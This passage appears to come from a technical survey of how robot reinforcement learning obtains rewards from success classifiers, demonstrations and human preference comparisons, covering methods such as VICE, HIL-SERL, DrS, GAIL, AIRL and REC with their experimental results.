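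Fu and colleagues also questioned the practice of adding up log-probabilities over a rollout. The sum rewards a robot for looking successful at every step, which suits balancing but not throwing. For a task that the robot has to complete only once, they maximize the probability of succeeding at least once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

When a simulated arm threw a block at a target, this reduced the block's closest distance to the target from 0.36 to 0.25, while the average distance hardly changed. These tests used a hand-written p. Small errors in a learned p would accumulate as in the calculation above. A failed rollout with p = 0.01 at each of 100 steps would be assigned a 63% chance of success.

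### Asking a person about the highest scores

VICE was impractical for a real robot because it needed many success examples and its learning algorithm used fresh data for every update, which meant millions of time steps. In 2019 Singh and colleagues addressed both problems by switching to an algorithm that can reuse old experience and having the robot request labels from a person during training.

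At regular intervals, their system picks the image with the highest success score since the last question and asks the user whether it shows a success. Singh and colleagues found that the usual approach in machine learning, asking about the images whose classification is least certain, worked poorly. The reward needs to be free of false positives in the states the policy is learning to reach, which are the ones with high scores, but it doesn't need to be accurate everywhere.

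The user supplied 80 images of success for each task and then answered between 25 and 75 questions. The next table compares the full method with versions that leave out the questions, VICE or both. Each result comes from ten test trials.

| Task | Questions | Robot time | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 90 min | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
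| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 h | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 h | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Ten trials is a small sample, but the fixed classifier's failure on all three tasks is hard to attribute to chance. The two remedies complement each other because VICE supplies many failure examples without human labeling, though some are mislabeled, and the user supplies a few reliable labels where a mistake would do the most harm.

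The cloth task also included a hand-written reward based on the gripper's distance from a goal position. With this reward, the robot moved its gripper straight to the goal and failed to drape the cloth. The reward was a weak baseline because it didn't measure the cloth, and the policy trained on it had no camera images. A fair comparison would need a hand-written reward that measures folds and wrinkles, which few engineers would want to write.

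A classifier can also reward more than one successful outcome. In the bookshelf task, several slots were empty, and the success images showed the book in more than one of them. The trained robot usually chose the nearest slot. A reward that measures similarity to a single goal image would have sent it to the same slot every time.

### Assembling a computer with HIL-SERL

Five years later, HIL-SERL used a simpler classifier than either of these methods. The engineer trained it before reinforcement learning began, as in the fixed-classifier baselines that failed badly, but the results were far better. Luo and colleagues tried the system on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard, mounting a car dashboard with two arms, flipping an object in a pan, and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Every individual policy succeeded in 100 out of 100 test trials. Training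 took 1 to 2.5 hours, except for fitting a timing belt onto pulleys, which took 6 hours.

A perfect score in 100 trials doesn't prove perfect reliability, because a policy that succeeds 97% of the time would have about a 5% chance of achieving it. But the computer booted after the robot had assembled the motherboard, which is some evidence of success that doesn't depend on a classifier or a rater.

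The classifier can't take all the credit. Each policy started with a small set of human demonstrations, usually 20 to 30. For most tasks, a person also watched the training and took over with a 3D mouse when the robot got stuck, often at first and less as it improved. Luo and colleagues measured how much this help contributed on three tasks:

| Training | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object |
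|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no human help | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of human data, no reward | 29% | 41% | 46% |

Without human help, the robot learned nothing from the classifier's reward, as expected with a sparse reward that a beginner never reaches. Imitating people without a reward gave mediocre results. For the memory card and the dashboard, the imitation baseline used the same number of attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar amount of correction, while for flipping it used 200 demonstrations. The demonstrations and corrections got the robot to its first successes, and the reward then made it reliable. The reward also made the robot faster, since discounting makes an early success worth more. Across all the tasks, HIL-SERL's policies took an average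 of 5.4 seconds, compared with 9.6 for imitation.

Human help may also explain why such a simple classifier was good enough. The help raises the share of real successes among the rewarded rollouts and keeps the robot near scenes like those in the classifier's training data. The operator can also notice if the robot starts collecting rewards for a failure. Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation, so it would be risky to assume that a five-minute classifier would be reliable without supervision.

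### Comparisons with hand-written rewards

Mohtasib, Neumann and Cuayáhuitl (2021), in *A Study on Dense and Sparse (Visual) Rewards in Robot Policy Learning*, compared formulas and classifiers directly, training policies on four rewards:

- a dense formula, minus the distance to the goal (or the pendulum's tilt)
- a sparse formula, 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere
- a dense classifier reward, 2p − 1
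- a sparse classifier reward, 0 if p is at least 0.5 and −1 otherwise

Each classifier was trained on images from ten demonstrations. Its network had a second output that estimated how far the demonstration had progressed. Training the network to make this estimate raised the classifier's accuracy from 91% to 95% on average, and policies trained with the more accurate classifier also succeeded more often.

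Across four learning algorithms, average success was 77.0% with the dense formula, 63.3% with the sparse formula, 56.9% with the dense classifier reward and 49.8% with the sparse one. One algorithm, PPO, failed on nearly everything and drags these averages down. Leaving it out gives a clearer picture:

| Task | Classifier accuracy | Dense formula | Sparse formula | Dense classifier | Sparse classifier |
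|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 100% | 98% | 86% | 98% | 71% |
| Push an object to a target | 99% | 93% | 89% | 83% | 79% |
| Reach a target, 7-joint arm | 95% | 89% | 84% | 65% | 58% |
| Reach a target, 2-joint arm | 87% | 99% | 67% | 47% | 47% |
| Average | 95% | 94% | 82% | 73% | 64% |

Policies trained with less accurate classifiers fell further behind those trained with the dense formula. On the pendulum, where the camera shows everything relevant, the dense classifier reward did as well as the dense formula. On the two reaching tasks, the arm sometimes hid the target, and Mohtasib and colleagues found that the classifier then misclassified the images. Much of the gap is therefore due to the camera's view, which did not affect the formulas because they used the simulator's exact positions.

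The classifiers also roughly doubled the training time, because a network had to process an image at every step. Mohtasib and colleagues consider this acceptable because it avoids having to write a reward. However, these reward formulas were one line long, so the classifiers saved little human effort.

### A learned reward with hand-written stages

Learning a classifier saves more work when the reward formula it replaces is complicated. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) studied tasks from ManiSkill, a simulated benchmark with expert-written dense rewards. The reward for opening a cabinet door has more than 100 lines of code and over 20 adjustable parameters. It covers the hand's distance from the handle, the grip angle, the door's speed and several other quantities, and ManiSkill's developers spent over a month on it.

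DrS replaces most of this with learned classifiers, but it keeps a hand-written outline of the task. For the door, the engineer writes two yes-or-no checks: whether the robot is grasping the handle and whether the door is open far enough. The benchmark's own success test provides the last one. The new code is seven lines long. These checks divide the task into stages, numbered from 0, and the reward for a state in stage k is

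R = k + ⅓ tanh(Dₖ)

Dₖ is the output of a classifier that learns to separate rollouts that got past stage k from those that didn't. The tanh function keeps its contribution to the reward between −⅓ and ⅓, so reaching the next stage always gives a higher reward than any available in the current one. For example, the reward is at most 1⅓ in stage 1 and at least 1⅔ in stage 2.

Labeling rollouts as successes or failures also makes the reward reusable, because the two kinds of rollout remain different however good the policy gets. In VICE, the classifier's two sets of data become more alike as the policy improves, until little difference remains. Mu and colleagues learned rewards on one set of objects, then used them to train new policies from scratch on others, such as 1,600 new objects for a pick-and-place task. The learned reward performed about as well as the experts' reward for picking up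 objects and turning faucets, but not for opening cabinet doors.

Two earlier kinds of classifier reward had no success on any of these tasks: a fixed classifier trained only on recorded data, and Singh and colleagues' method, even though Mu and colleagues let it check the true success condition without limit. Mu and colleagues suspect that a classifier that only recognizes the finished task gives too little guidance at the start of a long one. This limits how far the 2019 results apply, since they came from fairly short tasks.

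DrS took more work than writing seven lines of code, because it also used 100 to 200 demonstrations per group of tasks, all from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. The stages were also essential. When Mu and colleagues reduced the pick-and-place task to a single stage, the learned reward could no longer train new policies. The exact definitions of the stages mattered less. Loosening the "object is at the goal" check from 2.5 cm to 10 cm made little difference. So an engineer has to know the main steps of the task but can leave the fine tuning to the classifiers. On a real robot, each check would also need a sensor or a vision system.

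### Skipping the separate reward

A reinforcement learning algorithm usually learns a *value function*, which predicts the future return from the current state and action. With a classifier reward, one network estimates current success, and a second, the value function, uses those estimates to predict future success. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021), Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov removed the first network and trained the second directly on examples of success. They call this approach *example-based control*.

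The network outputs a number C for each state and action, and the ratio C/(1 − C) estimates the probability of future success. In training, success examples get the label 1. For every other recorded step, the algorithm takes the network's ratio w for the next step and uses the label γw/(1 + γw), where γ is the discount factor. If w is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the label is 0.331, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.495. Each step away from success therefore lowers the estimate by 1%, much as discounting lowers a reward.

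This reduces the opportunity for exploitation. A scene keeps a high value only if it resembles the success examples or leads to scenes that do. If the robot stays in a false success, repeated updates lower that scene's value.

With 200 success examples per task, the method did better than VICE and several other reward-learning methods on seven simulated manipulation tasks. It was the only one to make progress on hammering a nail and picking objects from a bin. In these seven tasks, the policy received exact positions instead of images. From images, it learned to reach for objects and clear one off a table, but Eysenbach and colleagues report that it struggled with harder image-based tasks. Its probabilities are also poorly calibrated, so a C that corresponds to 80% doesn't mean the robot will succeed eight times in ten.

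They also point out an ambiguity that affects every method based on success examples. Suppose a person collects examples of a tidy room and usually puts things on a shelf at eye level. A robot that mostly works near the floor may learn that high shelves are better, when the person used them only for convenience. The examples can't resolve the ambiguity because they don't record how often the person tried each shelf. It is safer to collect examples that the robot could plausibly produce itself.

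The main disadvantage for an engineer is that there is no reward to inspect. An engineer can test a success classifier on labeled images before the robot moves, and can use it to score rollouts from any policy. A value function describes what one policy is likely to achieve, so it can't replace the classifier for either purpose.

### Binary classifiers in 2026

Simple yes-or-no rewards are still used for precise assembly. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) builds on HIL-SERL and keeps the same kind of reward, giving 1 when the classifier's output is above 0.85 and 0 otherwise. A threshold that high should reduce false positives but miss some real successes. *PAKT* has operators guide the arm by hand instead of with HIL-SERL's 3D mouse, and it uses a better motion controller to carry out the policy's commands.

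On four insertion and assembly tasks, including one with a tray of data-center hardware, these changes cut the time per attempt by 23% to 48% and the number of human corrections by 62% to 86%. The evidence comes from one trained operator, and only one task had more than one training run. Still, the results suggest that the classifier had not been limiting HIL-SERL's performance on tasks like these.

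Another system uses success labels from people instead of a classifier. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced HIL-SERL's human corrections with automatic ones. When the robot strays more than 2 cm from a recorded demonstration, the system can guide it back, provided this doesn't mean going backward along the path. On five of six tasks, the robot reached 100% success at least as quickly as with human corrections.

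In 2019, Singh and colleagues considered it impractical to label every attempt by hand because training took so many attempts. Liu and colleagues' robot took only 8 minutes to learn to insert a USB plug. A person can judge every attempt in a run that short, so no classifier is needed. But Liu and colleagues wanted to free the operator from supervising the robot, and labeling by hand still requires someone to be there.

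## Learning a reward from demonstrations

A success classifier needs a recognizable end state, such as a plug in its socket. Good driving has no such state because it depends on the whole trip. But people can demonstrate it, and an algorithm can estimate the driver's trade-offs from the demonstration.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving to argue for learning a reward from demonstrations. *Apprenticeship learning* means learning a task by watching an expert, and *inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward from behavior. Drivers care about following distance, speed, pedestrians and the curb. They may slightly prefer the middle lane, and they don't like to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they did not think they could write down how much weight a reward function should give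 each of these factors.

### Matching the expert's features

The engineer first lists *features*, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a state, such as whether the car is in the right lane. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features, R = w · φ, where φ is the list of features and w the unknown list of weights. For any policy π, the discounted features add up to

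μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

and the expected return is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same μ therefore have the same return, whatever the weights are. If the distance between their μ's is at most ε, and the weights are scaled to have length 1 or less, their returns differ by at most ε. So a robot can do about as well as the expert, by the expert's own standards, without anyone finding out what those standards are.

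The algorithm looks for such a policy as follows:

1. Calculate μ for the expert from the demonstrations, and for an arbitrary starting policy.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is smaller than ε.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy on those weights, calculate its μ, and return to step 2.

The result is a collection of policies, at least one of which does nearly as well as the expert. A person can look through them and pick one.

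Abbeel and Ng tested learning a reward from demonstrations on a simulated highway, using 15 features: five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. The car always drove at 25 m/s, faster than the other traffic, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The "nice" style avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, while the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible.

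| | Nice: driver | Nice: policy | Nice: weight | Nasty: driver | Nasty: policy | Nasty: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colliding | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Left lane | 13.3% | 9.0% | +0.008 | 6.3% | 10.5% | +0.009 |
| Middle lane | 20.3% | 22.9% | +0.008 | 46.7% | 32.0% | +0.049 |
| Right lane | 59.8% | 60.4% | +0.032 | 47.0% | 57.6% | +0.058 |
| Off the road, right | 6.6% | 7.6% | −0.004 | 0% | 0% | −0.006 |

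The percentages are shares of time. The policies recognizably reproduced all five driving styles, though the nasty policy spent much less time in the middle lane than the demonstrator did. The method also gave collisions a positive weight when the driver sought them out, so the quality of the driving limits the quality of the learned reward.

Two minutes of driving is far less work than weeks of tuning weights. But the engineer still has to choose the features, so the learned reward can omit important attributes, as Knox and colleagues found with hand-written rewards. For example, if no feature describes pedestrians, the reward can't capture a demonstrator's habit of slowing down for them.

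### Helicopter aerobatics

The algorithm was harder to use on a real helicopter than in a highway simulator, because a bad intermediate policy could destroy the helicopter. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* used a reward for flips, rolls and fast circles with 24 features, such as squared position errors and squared changes in the controls. The intermediate weights from inverse reinforcement learning often gave policies that were unsafe to fly.

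The researchers therefore kept the idea but set the weights by hand. They compared the helicopter's flight with the pilot's and adjusted the weights on whatever differed most. For example, the real helicopter oscillated during flips under their first controller but not under the pilot, so they increased the penalty for changing the controls.

These rewards, like the earlier hand-written one for hovering, penalize distance from a target. For aerobatics, the target is a whole trajectory that must match the intended maneuver and be physically possible to fly. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) inferred that trajectory from a pilot's flights instead of continuing to write it by hand.

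The pilot flew each maneuver about ten times, and the researchers kept roughly the best five. Their algorithm treats each flight as a noisy copy of a single intended flight, faster in some places and slower in others. It uses a model of the helicopter's physics to estimate the intended flight and the timing of each copy together. Averaging the flights would not work, because the pilot reaches the same point at different times in different flights, and the average of several flyable paths may not be flyable. The researchers could also add advice like that given to a human student, such as that a flip should stay in one place.

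The clearest result came from the tic-toc, in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. Hand-written trajectories failed repeatedly, but the helicopter flew the inferred one successfully on the first attempt. On rolls, its position varied by about 2.3 meters, compared with 4.6 meters in earlier work with a hand-written trajectory. The newer system also had a more accurate model of the helicopter, so these results can't be attributed to the trajectory alone.

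The pilot agreed that the helicopter flew better than he had in his demonstrations. This was possible because his mistakes differed from flight to flight, so combining the flights removed many of them. A mistake he made every time would have stayed in the target.

Abbeel and colleagues still chose by hand how heavily to penalize each kind of deviation from the trajectory. A fairly wide range of choices worked, probably because the helicopter could fly very close to the target. Tracking a trajectory suits aerobatics because the goal is to fly that particular path. In drone racing, where the goal is a fast lap, Song and colleagues found that tracking a planned path made performance worse.

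### Why demonstrations don't determine the reward

Suppose a demonstrator drives in the middle lane for an entire trip. Either of these rewards explains the behavior perfectly:

- Reward A: +1 per second in the middle lane, 0 in the other lanes, −1 off the road
- Reward B: +1 per second in the middle lane, 0 off the road, −1 in the other lanes

If roadworks close the middle lane, a car trained on reward A moves to another lane, while a car trained on reward B drives off the road. The demonstration is consistent with both rewards because the driver never left the middle lane.

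This happened in Abbeel and Ng's highway experiment. One of the five driving styles was to stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars. The learned weights were +0.81 for the middle lane, −0.51 for the right lane and only −0.02 for driving off the road on the right. The resulting policy copied the driver well because it also stayed in the middle lane. But an engineer who reused those weights on a road without a middle lane would get a car that drives off the road on the right rather than use the right lane. Abbeel and Ng's guarantees cover only the policies, not the weights.

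A reward of zero everywhere also explains any demonstration, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call this problem degeneracy and treat it as a key issue for the field. More data alone does not solve it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the reward remains undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behavior. One reason is that adding potential-based shaping to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so an observer of that policy can't tell whether the reward includes shaping.

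### Training a discriminator

Feature matching depends on a person's list of features. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network that learns for itself what distinguishes the demonstrator from the policy. Their method, GAIL, works like this:

1. Record demonstrations as pairs of a state s and the action a that the demonstrator took in it.
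2. Run the current policy and record its pairs.
3. Update a discriminator D so that its output moves toward 1 on the demonstrator's pairs and toward 0 on the policy's.
4. Update the policy to get higher outputs from the discriminator, then return to step 2.

The policy thus earns reward when the discriminator mistakes it for the demonstrator. The two networks optimize the same quantity in opposite directions:

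min over π, max over D: E_demo[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

E_demo is an average over the demonstrations and E_π an average over the policy's behavior. H(π) measures how random the policy is, and λ sets how much to encourage randomness. The reward for the policy is −log(1 − D). (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way around, which reverses some signs but not the method.)

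With the best possible discriminator, the first two terms measure how much the policy and the demonstrator differ in the states they visit and the actions they take there. Minimizing them is like feature matching with a separate feature for every state-action pair. VICE alternates between the same steps but needs only examples of success.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from policies already trained on the true reward. GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, making a humanoid walk, it matched the expert however many demonstrations they gave it. *Behavioral cloning*, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions directly, never got above 60% on that task. On a simple reaching task, though, behavioral cloning needed less data than GAIL.

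GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice. In simulation, it took about as many steps as training the experts on the true reward. On a physical robot, that much practice could take more effort than writing a reward.

The choice of formula matters too. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use log D − log(1 − D) instead:

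| Discriminator output D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Reward log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

The first reward is always positive, so a policy can raise its return by prolonging the rollout, for example by stalling just before the goal. The second is negative when the behavior looks wrong, which reduces the incentive to prolong it.

### What remains when training ends

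As with VICE, constant retraining keeps a policy from exploiting the same error for long, but it also makes the discriminator a poor reward to reuse after training. If training succeeds completely, the policy behaves just like the demonstrator, and the discriminator's optimal output is 0.5 for every input. A new policy trained on the frozen discriminator would then receive a reward of 0.69 at every step, whatever it did.

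A discriminator saved earlier in training is not much better, because it has learned to tell the demonstrator from one particular policy, and a new policy may fail in other ways. DrS avoided this problem by training its discriminators to tell successes from failures instead.

Fu and colleagues' method, AIRL, keeps a usable reward by building the discriminator from two parts:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

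As in VICE, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a in state s, and f is learned. The reward log D − log(1 − D) then equals f − log π(a|s). When training succeeds, D is still 0.5 everywhere, but f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, so it is not constant.

That is informative, but it is tied to the place where the expert acted. In a maze where the only way around a wall is on the left, f learns that going left is good. If someone moves the opening to the right, a policy trained on f keeps heading for the blocked side. AIRL therefore splits f again:

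f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms have the form of potential-based shaping. They can absorb hints like "left is good here", leaving g(s) to describe which states are desirable in themselves. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and a technical condition on how states connect holds.

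They tested this by learning a reward in one setting and training a new policy on it in another. In the maze with the moved opening, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. They also learned a running reward from a simulated four-legged "ant", then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, and scored 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, and the original GAIL policy, transferred without retraining, scored −59.

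Restricting the reward to states can lower performance. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, with nothing changed between learning and testing, AIRL scored 1,839 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one. A state-only reward can't directly penalize motor effort, for example. AIRL performed about the same as GAIL at imitation in a fixed setting, so it is worth the extra trouble mainly when the engineer plans to reuse the reward.

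### Replacing thirteen terms with a dog

The most direct comparison with a hand-written reward comes from walking robots. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, trained a four-legged robot, the A1, to move at a commanded speed and turning rate. When rewarded only for following the command, the simulated robot moved by vibrating its legs violently, which tracked the command accurately but would have damaged a real robot.

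The usual remedy is to add *style* terms that discourage such behavior. The hand-written reward in the comparison had 13 style terms, including penalties for torque, joint acceleration, body tilt and hard contact with the ground. Their weights ranged from 0.00000025 to 10, partly because the terms use different units.

Escontrela and colleagues replaced all 13 with a discriminator trained on 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning. They first converted the dog's movements to the robot's body. The discriminator compares pairs of successive states instead of states and actions, since a recording of a dog doesn't include motor commands for a robot. In training, its target is 1 for the dog's movements and −1 for the robot's, and the style reward is

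r_style = max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²]

which is 1 when D = 1 and 0 when D = −1. The total reward is 0.65 times the style reward plus 0.35 times the task reward. The task reward is still a hand-written formula, with one term for the error in velocity and one for the error in turning rate. A few seconds of a dog walking can show how to move, but not where a user wants the robot to go.

The table shows the simulation results. The *cost of transport* is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed, so a lower value means the robot uses less energy to travel the same distance.

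| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual speed, dog style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Actual speed, hand-written style | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Actual speed, no style | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Cost of transport, dog style | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| Cost of transport, hand-written style | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport, no style | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |

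The dog-style policy used 21% to 32% less energy per unit of distance than the policy trained with the hand-written reward. The dog-style policy walked a little too slowly and the other walked a little too fast, by similar amounts. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the lower energy use comes from evolution, which has made dogs efficient walkers. A hand-written reward with a heavier penalty on energy might close part of the gap, but someone would have to find the right weight.

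On the physical robot, the dog-style policy followed speed commands and steered through a route with sharp turns. When the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s, it switched from a pace to a canter, as an animal would, although no one had written a rule for changing gait. The evidence from hardware is mostly qualitative, and the energy comparison comes only from the simulator.

Learning a reward from demonstrations saves effort only when a suitable demonstrator exists. A four-legged robot can copy a dog's movements, but a robot with wheels or an unusual gripper has no animal to copy.

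### Imitation plus a safety reward for driving

In driving, demonstrations are plentiful but rarely show what to do in an emergency. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study from the self-driving company Waymo, therefore combined human data with a small hand-written reward. They had more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. Their method maximizes

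E[Σ γᵗR] + λ E_demo[log π(a|s)]

The first term is the ordinary return, and the second rewards the policy for assigning high probability to the actions human drivers took. The human data enters the training objective directly, without a separate reward model. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Lu and colleagues had to choose its value by trial and error.

The hand-written reward R has two parts. The car loses up to 1 point as it gets closer than 1 meter to another vehicle, and up to 2 points as it approaches and crosses the edge of the road. R has no term for progress, traffic lights or comfort, so these all have to come from imitation.

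Lu and colleagues compared this with behavioral cloning, a relative of GAIL called MGAIL, and reinforcement learning on R alone. A failure is a segment in which the car collides or leaves the road. All the policies in the table trained on the hardest 10% of segments, as rated by a model that predicts collisions and near misses.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Progress compared with the human driver |
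|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Hand-written reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reward | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combination cut failures on the hardest segments by 38% compared with MGAIL. Across all segments, MGAIL failed slightly less often, but the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. A possible explanation is that demonstrations are a good guide to ordinary traffic, and an explicit collision penalty helps most where demonstrations are rare.

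The car made less progress because the formula doesn't penalize slow driving. Adding a small progress reward recovered much of the lost distance without making the car much less safe. For the same reason, the poor result for the hand-written reward alone is weak evidence against hand-written rewards in general. CaRL and GIGAFLOW, whose rewards include progress or reaching goals, drove well without any human data.

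Lu and colleagues also sorted 40 failures of each method by cause. MGAIL clipped other objects 16 times and left the road 8 times, compared with 8 and 2 for the combined method. But the combined method had 7 collisions from bad lane changes, while MGAIL had none. In another 15 cases, a car hit the policy's car after the policy departed from what the human driver had done. The other cars were replaying recordings and couldn't brake, so some of these crashes might not happen in real traffic.

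More recent driving work, such as SPACeR (2025) and the 2026 experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues, also combines human data with a hand-written reward. In the 2026 experiments, extra maps reduced collisions more than human data did, so varied practice seems more useful than human data for outcomes that a formula can describe. Demonstrations help more when there is no such formula, as with yielding at a stop line.

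## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Almost anyone can watch two attempts at a task and pick the better one, even if they couldn't demonstrate the task themselves, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot or a vertical loop by a drone. A preference reward model learns from these choices. It scores every step of a rollout, and training adjusts the scores until the clips people chose have higher total scores than the ones they rejected.

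### From choices to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), set the pattern that most later work follows:

1. Run the current policy and cut clips of one or two seconds from its rollouts.
2. Show a person two clips and record which one is better. The person can also call them equal, or skip a pair that is impossible to compare.
3. Fit the reward model to all the choices so far.
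4. Train the policy on the model's scores, then return to step 1.

Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. If R_A and R_B are the total scores of clips A and B, the probability that a person chooses A is

P(A) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(R_B − R_A)]

Suppose the reward model gives a jerky loop a total of 2.0 and a smooth loop 1.0, and the person picks the smooth one. The model gave that choice a probability of 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. The loss is the same cross-entropy that trains a success classifier, here −log 0.27 = 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the scores along the smooth loop and lowering those along the jerky one. Once the totals are 1.8 for the smooth loop and 1.2 for the jerky one, the probability is 0.65 and the loss is 0.44. The person never marks which moment was jerky,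 so the model has to learn that from many pairs.

The gap between two scores depends on how consistently people choose. If they pick smooth loops over jerky ones 73% of the time, the best-fitting gap is 1, and at 95% it is 2.9. If they pick the smooth loop every time, a larger gap always fits better, so training keeps widening it until some other part of the training stops it.

Adding 1 to the score of every step doesn't affect the fit, because two clips of equal length gain the same amount. But it can matter a lot when the policy trains, because scores that are all negative would again make an early crash worthwhile. Christiano and colleagues shift the scores to average zero and rescale them. They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. With this assumption, one careless click on a pair with a score gap of 10 adds 3 to the loss instead of 10.

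### A backflip from 900 choices

In the best-known result from 2017, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do a backflip, land upright and flip again. The researchers answered about 900 questions in less than an hour, while the policy collected about 70 hours of simulated experience.

According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same backflip. The formula multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends on height, backward movement and motor activity. It worked, but OpenAI calls the resulting flip "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from comparisons. This is only one task, judged by the people who developed the comparison method. A backflip also suits comparisons unusually well because it is easy to recognize but hard to describe in measured quantities.

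Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks that already had reward formulas. With 700 human choices per task, the policies did nearly as well as policies trained on the formulas, although training was less stable. Most of the choices came from contractors who knew nothing about the method and took three to five seconds per choice. On a task with a four-legged "ant", human choices worked better than choices generated from the formula, apparently because the instructions told people to favor an upright robot. The formula also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

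In a driving video game, an agent learned from about 1,300 human comparisons to drive alongside other cars, which the game's score does not reward.

People have to keep making comparisons while the policy trains. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, a policy for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played endless rallies. Singh and colleagues' fixed success classifiers failed for much the same reason.

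Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This reduced the number of questions needed on some tasks but made results worse on others. Asking for comparisons instead of numerical ratings had a clearer benefit, because people were much more consistent when comparing.

### A drone that learns the powerloop

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, applied the method to the powerloop, the vertical loop for which a hand-written reward agreed with a person's choices only 60.7% of the time. That reward has three terms:

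| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Circular motion | Speed along the target circle, up to a maximum | +0.5 |
| Plane | Distance from the vertical plane of the loop | −3 |
| Commands | Rapid changes in the commands | −0.008 for rotation, −0.0001 for thrust |

With these weights, drifting 10 cm out of the plane reduces the reward by 0.3 per step, as much as flying 0.6 m/s slower around the circle.

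Their method, *Reward Ensemble under Confidence* (REC), replaces the single reward model with five small networks. For each step, the average of the five outputs is the predicted reward, and their spread is a measure of uncertainty. REC adds up both over a clip. If μ is a clip's total and σ its uncertainty, the probability that a person chooses clip A is

P(A) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the totals differ by 1 and each clip has an uncertainty of 0.3, the predicted probability is 0.99. With an uncertainty of 1 each, it falls to 0.76. The Bradley–Terry model would give 0.73 in both cases.

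REC also adds a random bonus to the reward, which is larger where the five networks disagree. The bonus pushes the policy toward unfamiliar maneuvers, which the next round of questions can cover. This would be dangerous with a fixed reward model, because the policy would be pushed toward flights that the model is likely to score wrongly. Before each retraining, REC resets the network that did worst on the newest choices, which keeps the five from becoming too similar.

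To measure how well this works, Merk and colleagues used the hand-written formula instead of a person to label 1,000 comparisons. They then scored the trained policies with the same formula. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.
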